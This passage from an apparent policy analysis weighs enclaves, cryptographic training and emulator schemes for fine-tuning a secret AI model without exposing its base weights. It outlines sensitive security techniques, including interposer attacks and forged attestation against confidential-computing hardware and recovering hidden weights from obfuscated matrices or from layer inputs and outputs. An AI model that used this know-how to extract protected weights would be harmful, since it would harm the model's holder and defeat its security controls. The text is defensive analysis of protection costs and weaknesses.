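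Protected inference loses less performance than protected training. With well-configured software, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and 3 per cent on eight. The loss is smaller for long answers because reading the user's input requires a burst of communication, while producing each token of the answer requires little. With answers of only 256 tokens, the loss was 14 per cent. Poor configuration increases the loss much further. On one GPU, the standard version of a popular serving program lost 34 to 39 per cent because the GPU had to wait for an encrypted copy of each new token.

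Independent results for inference vary similarly widely. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4 to 8 per cent on Nvidia's older H100. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports overheads of 35 to 63 per cent on a single H200, lowest with large batches and long inputs. Software probably explains much of this spread, so a ministry should ask any supplier which configuration its figure is for.

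The Blackwell benchmark covers only one machine, which limits what it shows about training a leading model. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory between them. Training such a model at that precision therefore takes several machines. Protected mode blocks the direct path that GPUs in different machines normally use, so the data must pass through the main processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much time that adds, or how long attestation and start-up take. They also assumed the protection works and didn't audit any security property. Their employer has an interest in low figures, and outsiders can't repeat the training runs exactly because the models are in-house. The paired design still makes each comparison fairly credible.

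In an earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found far larger slowdowns when they trained six older models on four GPUs. Enclave protection made each training step 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights.

The difference is partly due to how the GPUs shared the work. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, every GPU had a full copy of the model and processed different examples, so the GPUs had to add up their gradients at every step. They sent GPT-2 XL's gradients in 142 batches. Each batch travelled around the ring of four GPUs in stages, with encryption and decryption at every stage. This required 4 × 142 × (4 − 1) = 1,704 cryptographic operations per step. Each GPU also processed only one example at a time, so it did little computation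 relative to the amount of encryption. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger batches cut the slowdown from 41.6 times to about three times.

Hardware probably explains more of the difference. Nvidia had not released drivers for encrypted training across several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs to run on the GPUs. They checked these programs against a real H100 enclave, but only with one GPU. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on Blackwell, Nvidia's own link encryption reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent. Asad and Grunseid's figures are therefore the better guide to current machines, while Lee and colleagues' results show how much performance a badly arranged job can lose. Lee and colleagues also mention a faster Nvidia mode that leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted, which makes it unsuitable for a holder that distrusts the host.

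Asad and Grunseid don't report a LoRA run, but its overhead can be estimated. If the model fits on one GPU and each GPU has a full copy, the GPUs exchange only the adapter's gradients. For the rank-16 example given earlier, that is 1/256 of the usual traffic, so encrypting it should add almost no time. A larger model has to be split across GPUs, which must then combine partial results in every layer whether or not W is being trained. LoRA removes about a third of the arithmetic but little of this traffic, so the overhead becomes a larger share of a shorter step. In the 41-billion-weight run, protection added 1.85 seconds to a 13.95-second step. Even if that step were all arithmetic, LoRA would cut it to 9.3 seconds, which makes the overhead at most about 20 per cent.

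### What the ministry would pay

We assume that the base model has 400 billion weights, that the ministry trains on its 200 million tokens three times, and that a B200 costs $5 per hour to rent. The results below scale with this assumed price.

LoRA takes about two multiplications per weight for each token, and each multiplication comes with an addition, which makes four operations. The job therefore needs

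**4 × 400 billion × 600 million = 9.6 × 10²⁰ operations.**

In the Blackwell benchmark, each GPU performed about 627 trillion operations per second without protection. At that rate the job takes 425 GPU-hours, or a little over two days on eight GPUs, and costs about $2,100. Protection adds about $280 if the overhead is 13 per cent and $425 if it is 20 per cent. If the ministry makes ten runs to find a good rank and learning rate, the total is about $24,000 to $26,000. Even with the threefold slowdown that remained after Lee and colleagues' tuning, a single run would cost $6,400.

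Running the adapted model costs far more. Eight GPUs rented around the clock cost about $350,000 a year, so a 3 per cent loss in speed costs about $10,500 and a 14 per cent loss about $49,000. Code audits, key servers and security staff would probably cost more than the slowdown. Other states could share much of that expense, since they can all use the same training program.

### Attacks by whoever controls the machine

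All of this assumes that the people who run the machine cannot extract secrets from the enclave. Since 2025, several research teams have shown that current products often fail to prevent this.

| Attack | Access needed | Products affected | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory | Extracted protected secrets |
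| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with current DDR5 memory; Nvidia's checks indirectly | Stole the keys that sign Intel's attestation reports |
| DDRop (2026) | Brief physical access, plus control of the server's software | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | On TDX, read protected memory and forged attestation |
| Mior (2026) | Software only | AMD SEV-SNP | Read and changed protected memory, forged attestation |
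| SKYFALL (2026) | Software only | AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted data from protected virtual machines |

The three physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) spent $159 on parts for a board that takes minutes to install. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first such attack to tamper with an up-to-date TDX system as well as read from it.

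These attacks exploit compromises that the makers accepted when they extended memory encryption from small enclaves to whole servers. Encrypting the same data at the same address always gives the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Chuang and colleagues used this to work out signing keys. The processor also can't check whether the encrypted data it reads are current. De Meulemeester and colleagues made the memory silently discard certain updates, and the processor kept using the old contents.

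Forged attestation is the most damaging result for the base weights. During training, the weights are mostly in the GPUs' own memory, which the interposers don't touch. But a host that can forge a report can get the weight key without attacking the GPUs, by presenting an unprotected machine to the holder's server as a protected one. Chuang and colleagues did something close to this when they ran GPU programs without protection while passing Nvidia's checks.

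The chip makers' responses give a holder little reassurance. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope and lists three recent generations of server processor to which the research applies. One of them, Xeon 6, includes the processor in Asad and Grunseid's benchmark machine. AMD plans no mitigations for another physical attack, described in its bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, because its published threat model excludes such attacks. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, AMD took the same position on TEE.fail, while Nvidia acknowledged the issue and was reportedly preparing a statement. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes no update can repair the memory encryption of current processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that fixing this weakness requires new hardware.

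The software-only attacks are also worrying, because the host can carry them out without opening the machine. *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* both assume an attacker who already controls the server's privileged software, as any host does. Updates can often fix such vulnerabilities, but a host that wants the weights has no reason to install the updates, so the holder's key server should refuse any machine whose attestation report shows outdated firmware.

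How much protection remains depends on where the machine is. *TEE Anchor* points out that a tightly guarded data centre is harder to attack, because an attacker has to get in and install the device. Chuang and colleagues report that some users now verify that a server is in a secure cloud facility, or are preparing to accept only individual processors known to be in safe places. These measures help against a thief or a rogue technician, but less against a government, and De Meulemeester and colleagues count access compelled by law enforcement or governments among the possible routes of attack. The base weights may therefore be less safe in a commercial data centre on the beneficiary state's territory than in the same company's building abroad.

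If the ministry hosts the machines, the holder loses most of its physical protection. Checking a machine's location only confirms that it is with the ministry, which must not read the weights. The holder can still keep the key server abroad, approve each job and refuse further keys, but none of this helps once someone has used a forged report to obtain the weight key. The ministry could also keep its copy of the encrypted weights and decrypt it if the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption years later.

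The holder could demand sealed machines, cameras and guards from a country that both sides trust, though the state would then host the machines mostly in name. The holder could also limit state-hosted training to models whose loss it could tolerate. Google seems to find the risk acceptable for some customers, since it offers Gemini on their own premises. For the most dangerous models, RAND recommends protection that withstands physical attacks, which Intel and AMD don't claim to provide.

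### Keeping only part of the model in the enclave

Some designs put only a small part of the model inside the enclave and disguise the rest, so that most of the computation can run on ordinary GPUs. *ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025) applies this to LoRA training. It keeps the input, output and normalisation layers inside the enclave and disguises the large weight matrices with random rotations before sending them to the GPUs.

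A rotation R changes the direction of a list of numbers but not its length, and Rᵀ reverses it. The enclave sends out the disguised weights WRᵀ and the disguised input Rx. The outside GPU multiplies them and gets

**(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx,**

which is the correct answer, although the GPU has seen neither W nor x. For example, weights of (3, 4) and an input of (1, 2) give 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (−2, 1), and their product is still 8 + 3 = 11.

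Frikha and colleagues tested GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion weights on four sets of questions. The largest model averaged 58.3 per cent accuracy with the method and 58.6 per cent without it. The method kept 5.2 per cent of that model's weights inside the enclave, a share they estimate would fall below 0.5 per cent for a 405-billion-weight model. Rotations were essential, because with arbitrary random matrices rounding errors built up until the model got every answer wrong on one of the four sets.

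The security evidence is much weaker. Frikha and colleagues used a second GPU to stand in for the enclave and assumed that the host does its job honestly but tries to learn what it can. They also left the adapter outside the enclave. They argue that the host can't recover W because infinitely many combinations of weights and inputs would produce the values it sees. But rotations preserve lengths and angles, so the disguised weights in the small example still have length 5. A host that can guess roughly what the original weights looked like can use these lengths and angles to narrow down the possibilities.

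Later attacks on related designs give reason for caution. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes a series of schemes that reorder, rescale or mask the weights, and calls them heuristic combinations of algebraic tricks. An attack called ArrowMatch defeated reordering and rescaling by comparing the disguised weights with a public model. Its inventors proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) then broke ArrowCloak too, reconstructing the hidden weights without querying the model or using any of the enclave's secrets.

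Both attacks rely on the public model that the secret one was fine-tuned from. They are less of a threat to a closed base model, which usually has no such public starting point. That protection would weaken if the holder released a close relative of the model or an earlier version leaked. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) exploits a different weakness, in systems that save time by drawing their random masks from a fixed set prepared in advance. Because the masks were reused, the researchers could undo the disguise one layer at a time until they had all the weights.

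*Amulet* (2025), a newer design, makes the stronger claim that its disguised weights contain no information about the originals. This claim rests on the paper's own analysis, and the method covers inference, not training. Training would also expose gradients and a changing adapter to the outside GPU, so it would need a separate proof.

Partial designs made more sense when enclaves were small or had no access to a GPU. A Blackwell machine can hold an entire model in protected memory, which adds 10 to 13 per cent to training time, or about $280 in the ministry's case. Avoiding that expense does not justify giving the host a disguised copy of nearly all the base weights, which it could keep and attack for as long as it likes.

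## Can cryptography alone protect the weights during training?

An enclave protects the base weights only as long as the chip's secrets stay hidden, and a host with the right circuit board can extract some of them. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) and homomorphic encryption (HE) rely on mathematics instead. A host could open the machine and copy its entire memory without learning any number that the protocol keeps secret. Most published training protocols don't keep the base weights secret, although a holder that distrusts the country where the machines are would want them kept secret.

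### Calculating with split numbers

In many MPC protocols, the random-looking pieces of a secret number, or *shares*, come from arithmetic that works like a clock. On a clock with 100 positions, a count that passes 99 starts again at 0. To split a weight of 7, the holder gives one server a random number, say 62, and the other server 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which is 7 on this clock. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so neither server learns anything about the weight. (Real protocols typically use a clock with 2⁶⁴ positions and scale fractions up to whole numbers.)

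Suppose the ministry splits an input of 3 into 91 and 12 in the same way. The servers can add the weight and the input without communicating. The first gets 62 + 91 = 53 on the clock and the second gets 45 + 12 = 57, and these shares add up to 10 on the clock. The servers can also multiply a secret by a public number without communicating, since each multiplies its own share.

Multiplying two secrets is harder. (62 + 45) × (91 + 12) expands into four terms, and two of them, 62 × 12 and 45 × 91, need one share from each server. The servers can't send each other those shares, because that would reveal the secrets.

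The usual solution is a *Beaver triple*, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. A neutral dealer splits all three between the servers in advance. Let a = 23 and b = 54, so that c = 1,242, or 42 on the clock. The servers jointly reveal the weight minus a, which is 84, and the input minus b, which is 49. Both results look random, because a and b are random and the servers use them only once. The product is then

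**84 × 49 + 23 × 49 + 84 × 54 + 42 = 9,821,**

which is 21 on the clock, or 7 × 3. No term multiplies two secret numbers, so each server can compute its part from its own shares of a, b and c. But the servers had to exchange messages to reveal 84 and 49. They can do this for many independent multiplications at once, but a multiplication that uses an earlier result has to wait for another round of messages.

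The method fails if the servers pool their shares. The holder and the state could each run one server, since neither wants to give its secret away, but they would still need a dealer that colludes with neither. Both would also have to follow the protocol. *SecP-Tuning* (2025), which describes one of the training methods below, acknowledges that real parties may cheat and that guarding against this significantly increases the overhead. None of the MPC overheads in this section accounts for that protection.

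### Why training costs more than multiplication

A language model applies functions between its matrices that involve more than addition and multiplication. One of them, softmax, determines how strongly each token attends to every other token. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum. To keep the numbers manageable, the program first finds the largest score and subtracts it from every score.

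Servers can approximate an exponential with multiplications. *PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that eˣ is close to (1 + x/n)ⁿ when n is large. With n = 128, the servers divide x by 128, add 1 and square the result seven times, exchanging messages at every squaring. For x = −1 they get 0.3664, compared with the true value of 0.3679.

Comparisons are worse, because the servers have to convert their shares into separate bits and run a logic circuit on them. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparing one pair of 64-bit numbers requires 432 bytes of communication per party. A 512-token text has 512 rows of 512 attention scores, and finding the largest score in every row takes about 262,000 comparisons. That is 113 megabytes per party for one attention head, and a model has hundreds of heads.

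Training adds a backward pass, which needs the derivative of each of these functions. The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, then adds divisions and square roots. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps running averages of each trained weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second.

*SecP-Tuning* reports the resulting time and communication for RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with 24 layers and about 355 million weights that is mainly useful for classifying text. One step of full fine-tuning on 512-token inputs took about ten minutes and 970 gigabytes of communication. The forward pass accounted for 260 gigabytes, the backward pass for 691 and the optimizer for 19.

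### What training under MPC takes

SecP-Tuning removes the backward pass. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a *soft prompt*, a short list of artificial tokens that goes in front of every input. The model's owner splits the weights into shares for two servers, and the data owner does the same with its prompt and text. The servers run a forward pass on the shares and return shares of the result. The data owner combines them, calculates the loss on its own machine and adjusts the prompt. Without gradients, it has to search by trial and error, testing 20 candidate prompts per step for up to 400 steps. Replacing softmax with a function built from cosines cut the communication for a 512-token forward pass from 205 to 57 gigabytes.

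From 16 examples per category, RoBERTa-large learned to tell positive from negative film reviews (SST-2) with 88 per cent accuracy. A full run took 8.8 hours and 14.2 terabytes. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, it scored 53 per cent, barely better than guessing. Replacing softmax with a substitute that takes less computation also lowered accuracy. On Yelp reviews, the same trial-and-error search scored 91.5 per cent with ordinary softmax and 85.2 per cent with the substitute.

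Xie and colleagues instead ran the entire training step under MPC, including the backward pass and optimizer. They trained a rank-4 LoRA adapter on the last eight layers of RoBERTa-large, again with 16 examples per category. Two servers, each with one A100 GPU, exchanged shares over a simulated network, either local at 3 gigabits per second or long-distance at 200 megabits per second.

| Task | Average tokens per example | Accuracy without protection | Accuracy under MPC | Hours, local network | Hours, long-distance network | Terabytes per party |
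|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17 | 86.7% | 86.4% | 2.5 | 27.7 | 3.9 |
| AG News (topics) | 56 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 6.1 | 68.1 | 10.7 |
| RTE | 68 | 66.5% | 65.0% | 6.5 | 68.4 | 11.4 |
| Yelp | 100 | 92.0% | 90.3% | 11.8 | 126.2 | 20.5 |

To get this close to ordinary accuracy, VeilTune had to handle errors that ordinary training doesn't have. After each multiplication, the servers cut surplus digits off their own shares, and very occasionally this makes the result wrong by about 2³². One training step involves millions of these cuts. Adam's running averages would carry a single such error into every later step, so VeilTune checks the size of the gradients and cancels any step that looks corrupted. It cancels steps using a secret bit, so neither party learns which ones. Without the check, a run on RTE ended at 52.7 per cent accuracy.

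VeilTune cancelled about 10 per cent of the training steps on SST-2 and half of them on Yelp, where the texts are longer. This did little harm, but a ministry would be training on judgments with thousands of tokens. If failures occur independently for each token, a batch with ten times as many tokens as Yelp's would be processed without a failure about once in a thousand tries. The ministry would then need an exact method of cutting digits, which requires more communication.

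On SST-2, VeilTune was 26 times faster than full fine-tuning under MPC (2.5 hours against 65.9) and 3.5 times faster than SecP-Tuning. Xie and colleagues took both slower times from *SecP-Tuning*, whose developers had measured them on their own machines. The larger speedup is also partly due to VeilTune treating the base weights as public, whereas full fine-tuning under MPC kept every weight split between the servers. Because the base weights are public, the data owner can run the first 16 layers on its own machine without protection, and multiplying by W in the remaining eight takes no communication.

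Even with public weights, training would take far too long for the ministry. VeilTune made 150 passes over the SST-2 training set, which has 32 sentences and about 544 tokens in all, in 2.5 hours. At that speed, three passes over the ministry's 200 million tokens (600 million in total) would take about two years on RoBERTa-large.

A model with 400 billion weights might have 120 layers, each 16 times as wide as RoBERTa-large's. The communication for functions like softmax grows with both depth and width. Scaling up the SST-2 figures gives about 10 gigabytes per token and 6 exabytes (6 million terabytes) for the whole job, which would take nearly four years to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second link.

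Faster links don't remove the delay between messages. A VeilTune step takes 1,208 rounds of messages before the optimizer starts, and deeper models need more. A model with 120 layers would need about 18,000. At 40 milliseconds per round trip, the servers would spend 12 minutes of every step waiting. To shorten that wait, the holder's server and the state's server would have to be close together, which again raises the question of whose territory they are on.

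### How intermediate results give away an adapter

VeilTune keeps every intermediate value secret because earlier protocols, which showed some of them to the data owner, turned out to leak. Xie and colleagues assume that the adapter belongs to the model's owner and must stay hidden from the data owner. A holder might insist on this arrangement with a state. Xie and colleagues attacked three protocols, adapting each to protect the same kind of adapter. SAP shows the data owner hidden representations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. PrivTuner, which uses HE, and SecP-Tuning show only logits, the model's final scores for each answer.

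In the attack, the data owner records the values it sees during one training step, then trains its own adapter on the public base model until the two together produce the same values. On SST-2, when the data owner used hidden representations from one batch of 32 examples, its copy agreed with the original on 99.2 per cent of test inputs. When it used final scores, agreement was 97.8 per cent under PrivTuner and 94.3 per cent under SecP-Tuning, after it had slipped 512 extra sentences into its batch.

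SST-2 makes the attack look more impressive than it is, because a model the data owner trained on its own 32 sentences already agreed about 90 per cent of the time. RTE is a better test because the data owner's own model reached about 72 per cent agreement, while the best copies reached 83 to 93 per cent.

This is consistent with the protocols' security proofs, which allow the data owner to see these values but don't cover how much the owner can work out from them. The owner can sometimes recover the base weights completely.

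### Training on encrypted data

Frery and colleagues designed their HE protocol at Zama, an encryption company. The data owner keeps the adapter, and a server holds W. According to *Encrypted fine-tuning*, part of Zama's software documentation, the server also runs the backward pass through the large layers, while the data owner calculates the loss and updates the adapter.

In Frery and colleagues' test with Llama-3.2-1B, a training step on 16 tokens took 3,458 seconds on a laptop GPU, or about 216 seconds per token. At that rate, training on ten million tokens, a twentieth of the ministry's court decisions, would take about 68 years.

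A laptop GPU is slow, and the work can be split across many GPUs. A thousand laptop GPUs could each process different texts and add up their adapter gradients at the end of each step, which would cut the 68 years to 25 days. A data-centre GPU might be a hundred times faster than the laptop's. But the ministry wants to process 60 times as many tokens, through a model with about 400 times as many weights. If the time grows in proportion to both, the job needs about 16,000 GPU-years even at that speed. At the earlier price of $5 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $720 million, compared with about $2,400 in an enclave, and the HE protocol still wouldn't protect W.

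### Solving for the weights

If the holder used Zama's protocol with a secret model instead of a public one, the ministry could calculate the weights. For every token and every large layer, the ministry encrypts the layer's input x, sends it to the server and decrypts the result, Wx. It then knows the layer's input and output, and each pair gives a set of linear equations in which only the weights W are unknown.

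Take a layer with one output and two weights. The input (1, 2) gives 11 and the input (1, 1) gives 7. The second weight must be 11 − 7 = 4, so the first is 3. A layer with N inputs works the same way. The client puts N inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the N outputs as the columns of Y. Then Y = WX, and if none of the inputs is a combination of the others,

**W = YX⁻¹.**

Recovering a matrix with 2,048 inputs takes 2,048 independent tokens. At 16 tokens per step, that is 128 steps, or about five days on the laptop GPU. The same tokens pass through every layer, so they reveal all matrices of that width at once. The values carry rounding errors, but the client can use more tokens and find the best-fitting W. The backward pass gives more equations, since the client sends g and receives Wᵀg. The ministry would have 200 million tokens and could do all this without breaking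 the protocol.

According to Zama's documentation, over 99 per cent of a large model's weights can stay outsourced. The client then doesn't have to store them, which is useful for a laptop, but this doesn't make the weights secret.

In *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model*, Zhang, Zheng and Bao (2025) warn of this weakness, which lets an attacker calculate a linear layer's weights by varying the inputs and watching the outputs. They propose disguising the layer so that extracting its weights is as hard as *learning with errors*, a standard cryptographic problem that involves solving linear equations containing small errors, in clock arithmetic like that above.

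This system covers only inference, though, and protects only the LoRA matrices, while an open base model runs on the client's machine. The holder should also check what the client receives, because a client that gets accurate values of Wx can still fit an approximate W, however the server computed them.

### What hiding the weights would add

One way to repair the HE protocol is to stop sending Wx back. The server then has to compute the nonlinear functions, the loss and the adapter's updates on encrypted data too. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) describes an early version of this design. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that is about eight times faster.

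If the holder runs the server, it can read its own weights as usual while the ministry's data stay encrypted throughout. The ministry receives only encrypted predictions and decrypts them. It also needs the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into numbers, so the holder would have to release that part of the base weights. Zhang and colleagues analyse only the protection of the client's data, so a holder would want a separate proof that the encrypted results don't reveal information about W.

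The extra encrypted work is slow because every multiplication adds noise to an encrypted number. In FELID, the server can do nine multiplications in a row before it must refresh the number, an operation called bootstrapping. One training batch of 16 texts, each 128 tokens long, took 650 seconds on an H200 data-centre GPU, and 407 of those seconds were spent on 919 refreshes. The model had only two layers, with about 14 million weights between them.

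Accuracy is less of an obstacle. The encrypted model averaged 73.6 per cent on three tests, against 75.5 per cent for the same training without encryption, although both versions used a simpler function in place of softmax. *PriFT* (Ma, Makri and Zisaric, 2026) also found that training with off-the-shelf HE and MPC software can come close to the accuracy of ordinary training.

FELID's matrix arithmetic took 232 of the 650 seconds, and that time grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. With 400 billion weights, it would take about 53 minutes per token. The ministry's job would need around 61,000 GPU-years and cost $2.7 billion, excluding bootstrapping. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even $270 million would be absurd for one adapter.

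All this assumes that the holder runs the server. If an outside company or the state hosts it, the holder has to encrypt W as well, and the server would then multiply encrypted numbers by encrypted numbers. FELID already does this for the small LoRA matrices, but those products require relinearization, a compute-heavy operation that products with readable weights don't need. The holder and the ministry would also need a joint key, since neither can let the other decrypt its secret. None of the HE training systems above attempts this.

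With MPC, the servers can split W between them like any other secret, as in SecP-Tuning. Each multiplication by W then needs a Beaver triple made of matrices. In the version that You and colleagues describe, the servers exchange masked copies of the input and of W. With 64-bit numbers, each server sends about 540 megabytes for the masked copy of an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, or 3.2 terabytes for 400 billion weights. LoRA never changes W, so the servers could exchange the masked copy of W once and reuse it throughout training, with a fresh mask for each input.

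Keeping W secret, however, requires more arithmetic at every step. When W is public, each server multiplies its share of the input by W, for a total of two matrix multiplications. When W is secret, each server does two and the dealer does one, for a total of five. All of these multiplications use 64-bit whole numbers, which GPUs handle much more slowly than the 16-bit numbers used in normal training.

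Hiding W would affect VeilTune more, because the data owner could no longer run the first 16 layers on its own. The forward pass under MPC would then cover 24 layers instead of eight. On SST-2, this would raise communication per step from 26 to about 65 gigabytes, before counting any masked copies of W. Hiding W might therefore multiply VeilTune's overhead several times over, but training a large model this way is infeasible even when W is public.

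The protocol from You et al. aims to protect the model's parameters as well as the clients' data, but it splits only the parameters that training changes. The clients hold the frozen base weights in readable form.

| Protocol | Largest model in the tests above | Can the data owner read W? | Can the server read W? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zama (HE) | Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | Yes |
| VeilTune (MPC) | RoBERTa-large | Yes | Yes |
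| FELID (HE) | Two-layer model | Only the embedding layer | Yes |
| SecP-Tuning (MPC) | RoBERTa-large | Only the embedding layer | Not unless the two servers collude |

RoBERTa-large therefore seems to be the largest model that anyone has trained in 2025 or 2026 with both the base weights and the data hidden by cryptography. The ministry's model would be over a thousand times larger. SecP-Tuning produces only a soft prompt, and full fine-tuning on the same system took 65.9 hours and 67 terabytes to learn from 32 film reviews.

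### Running the adapter afterwards

The ministry would need the same protection every time it used the adapter to draft a ruling. Cryptographic inference is more advanced than cryptographic training, but it is still not practical for this use. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for hosted AI models, most tests stop at models about the size of BERT, a small language model from 2018. PUMA, the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights, took about five minutes per generated token, using three servers that all followed the protocol. At that rate, a 500-token passage would take about 42 hours.

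The ministry could train its adapter under cryptography and then run it in an enclave. But the base weights would then sit in that enclave for years, exposed to every attack that the cryptography had avoided during training.

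## Can a state train on its own machines with a substitute or part of the model?

Cryptographic training would cost the justice ministry hundreds of millions of dollars, and an enclave's security depends on its chips. The ministry could avoid both problems by training on ordinary machines in its own building if the holder gave it a degraded copy of the model, a few of the real layers, or only the model's scores for each possible next token. Researchers have measured fairly well how much quality is lost with each option, but they know much less about how much of the model each one reveals.

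### Training around an emulator

Xiao and colleagues call their emulator scheme *offsite-tuning*. The state trains the real layers at the two ends of the model, and the emulator stands in for the large middle. In their 2023 test on OPT-1.3B, an open model with 24 layers, they trained the first two and the last two.

The holder builds the emulator by dropping layers at regular intervals from the 20-layer middle, leaving 8. It can also use distillation, training the emulator on general text until its output resembles that of the real middle. The emulator stays fixed while the state trains the outer layers, but gradients pass back through it, so the first two layers get roughly the same corrections as they would with the real middle. Once the state returns the outer layers, the holder puts them around the real middle.

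Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for success. The finished model must beat the untuned one, or the training was pointless. It must also beat the tuned emulator, or the state could just use the emulator and would not need the holder. And it should perform nearly as well as a fully fine-tuned model.

They tested this on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones.

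| OPT-1.3B on WikiText | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Untuned full model | 31.48 |
| Tuned emulator | 15.54 |
| Full model with the trained outer layers plugged in | 13.15 |
| Full fine-tuning | 12.52 |

All three conditions hold, but the second only narrowly. Measured by loss, the logarithm of perplexity, the plugged-in layers achieve 95 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and the emulator alone achieves 77 per cent. The tuned emulator beat the untuned full model on six of eight sets of questions and tied on a seventh. The holder would therefore have given away a useful model, and a state that fears losing access might be happy to keep it, since it could run the emulator at home without anyone's permission.

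The state can train a LoRA adapter inside the outer layers instead of training those layers in full. When Xiao and colleagues did this, they trained 590,000 parameters instead of 201 million, and perplexity was 13.20.

### A better emulator gives away more

Without distillation, the finished OPT model had a perplexity of 14.63 and the tuned emulator 18.44. Distillation lowered these by about 1.5 and 2.9 points respectively. This is a problem for the holder, because distillation improved the substitute it hands to the customer more than it improved the finished model.

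Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, try to separate the two effects. An emulator has to send back good gradients, but it doesn't have to predict well itself. If compression changes the weights from w to w + δ, the holder should look for the δ that minimises

**|∇ℓ(w + δ) − ∇ℓ(w)| − λ(ℓ(w + δ) − ℓ(w)),**

where ℓ is the loss and ∇ℓ its gradient. The first term is small when the emulator's gradients match the original's. The second rewards the holder for making the emulator's predictions worse, and λ sets how much that counts.

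This partly worked. Averaged over the eight question sets, the finished OPT-1.3B scored 49.8 per cent, almost the same as full fine-tuning (49.9), and the tuned emulator scored 45.0. Xiao and colleagues' distilled version had scored 49.0 and 46.6, so the gap between the two doubled from 2.4 points to 4.8. But the tuned emulator still beat the untuned full model, which scored 42.5. The same was true for OPT-6.7B (50.2 against 48.4) and LLaMA-7B (52.1 against 49.8).

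An emulator much weaker than the full model can still train a usable adapter. *EMLoC* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaced each matrix of an 8-billion-weight vision-language model with the product of two thin ones, leaving a quarter of the weights. Even after training, this emulator scored only 4.0 per cent on questions about web pages, while the full model with the same adapter scored 79.6. Much of that score presumably reflects the full model's own ability, but adapters trained on a 5-billion-weight emulator also improved larger models, raising the 26-billion-weight model from 77.1 to 80.9 and the 38-billion-weight model from 79.0 to 82.1.

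The method was designed to save memory, and the user has the full model throughout. If the model were secret, its holder would have to build the emulator, which in this method requires 64 sample inputs from the user's task, and then correct the finished adapter for the difference between the emulator's matrices and the real ones. The ministry could perhaps supply published judgments as samples.

An emulator can score poorly and still reveal many of the model's weights, because dropping some layers leaves the others intact. For OPT-6.7B, Xiao and colleagues skipped distillation, so the data owner would receive 22 of the model's 32 layers unchanged. Yao and colleagues' emulators keep 60 to 70 per cent of the weights of the part they compress. These schemes therefore breach non-release for a large share of the base weights. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out someone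 reconstructing the full model from the emulator and adapter.

### Emulators for larger models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Train Small, Infer Large*, 2025) used a similar method on models with 70 billion weights, also to save memory. They removed roughly two-thirds of Llama 2 70B's weights, briefly retrained the rest on general text and rounded them to 4 bits. They then trained a LoRA adapter on this smaller model, filled the adapter's missing rows and columns with zeros, and attached it to the full model. The full model's score on school mathematics rose from 52 to 57 per cent, while a 13-billion-weight model that was tuned directly scored 37. The full model's score on common-sense reasoning rose only from 68.7 to 69.1.

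Removing weights at random worked about as well as carefully choosing which to remove. For Llama 3.1 70B, retraining on only 13 million tokens was enough to get good adapters from the pruned model. These results suggest that a holder could make an emulator with little compute, but a state could perhaps repair a deliberately weakened one with just as little.

Newer work still faces the trade-off. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *FedProxy* that offsite-tuning consistently performed worse than ordinary fine-tuning on two 7-billion-weight models. They let the data owners train a much larger part of the model, then copied the trained layers back over the originals. This came close to ordinary fine-tuning, but in one version the holder had to send out half of the model's real layers.

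The state should also compare any emulator with an open model of the same size. In Lin and colleagues' tests, an emulator half the size of the 8-billion-weight model produced an adapter that scored 85.2 on web pages, while an ordinary 4-billion-weight model, tuned directly, scored 84.8. On questions about food from different cultures, the scores were 48.8 and 48.6. The advantage was larger for infographics (69.9 against 64.6), presumably because the big model's general skill matters more there. If the gain is as small as 0.4 points, the ministry might prefer the open model, which it can keep.

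### Splitting the model between the two sides

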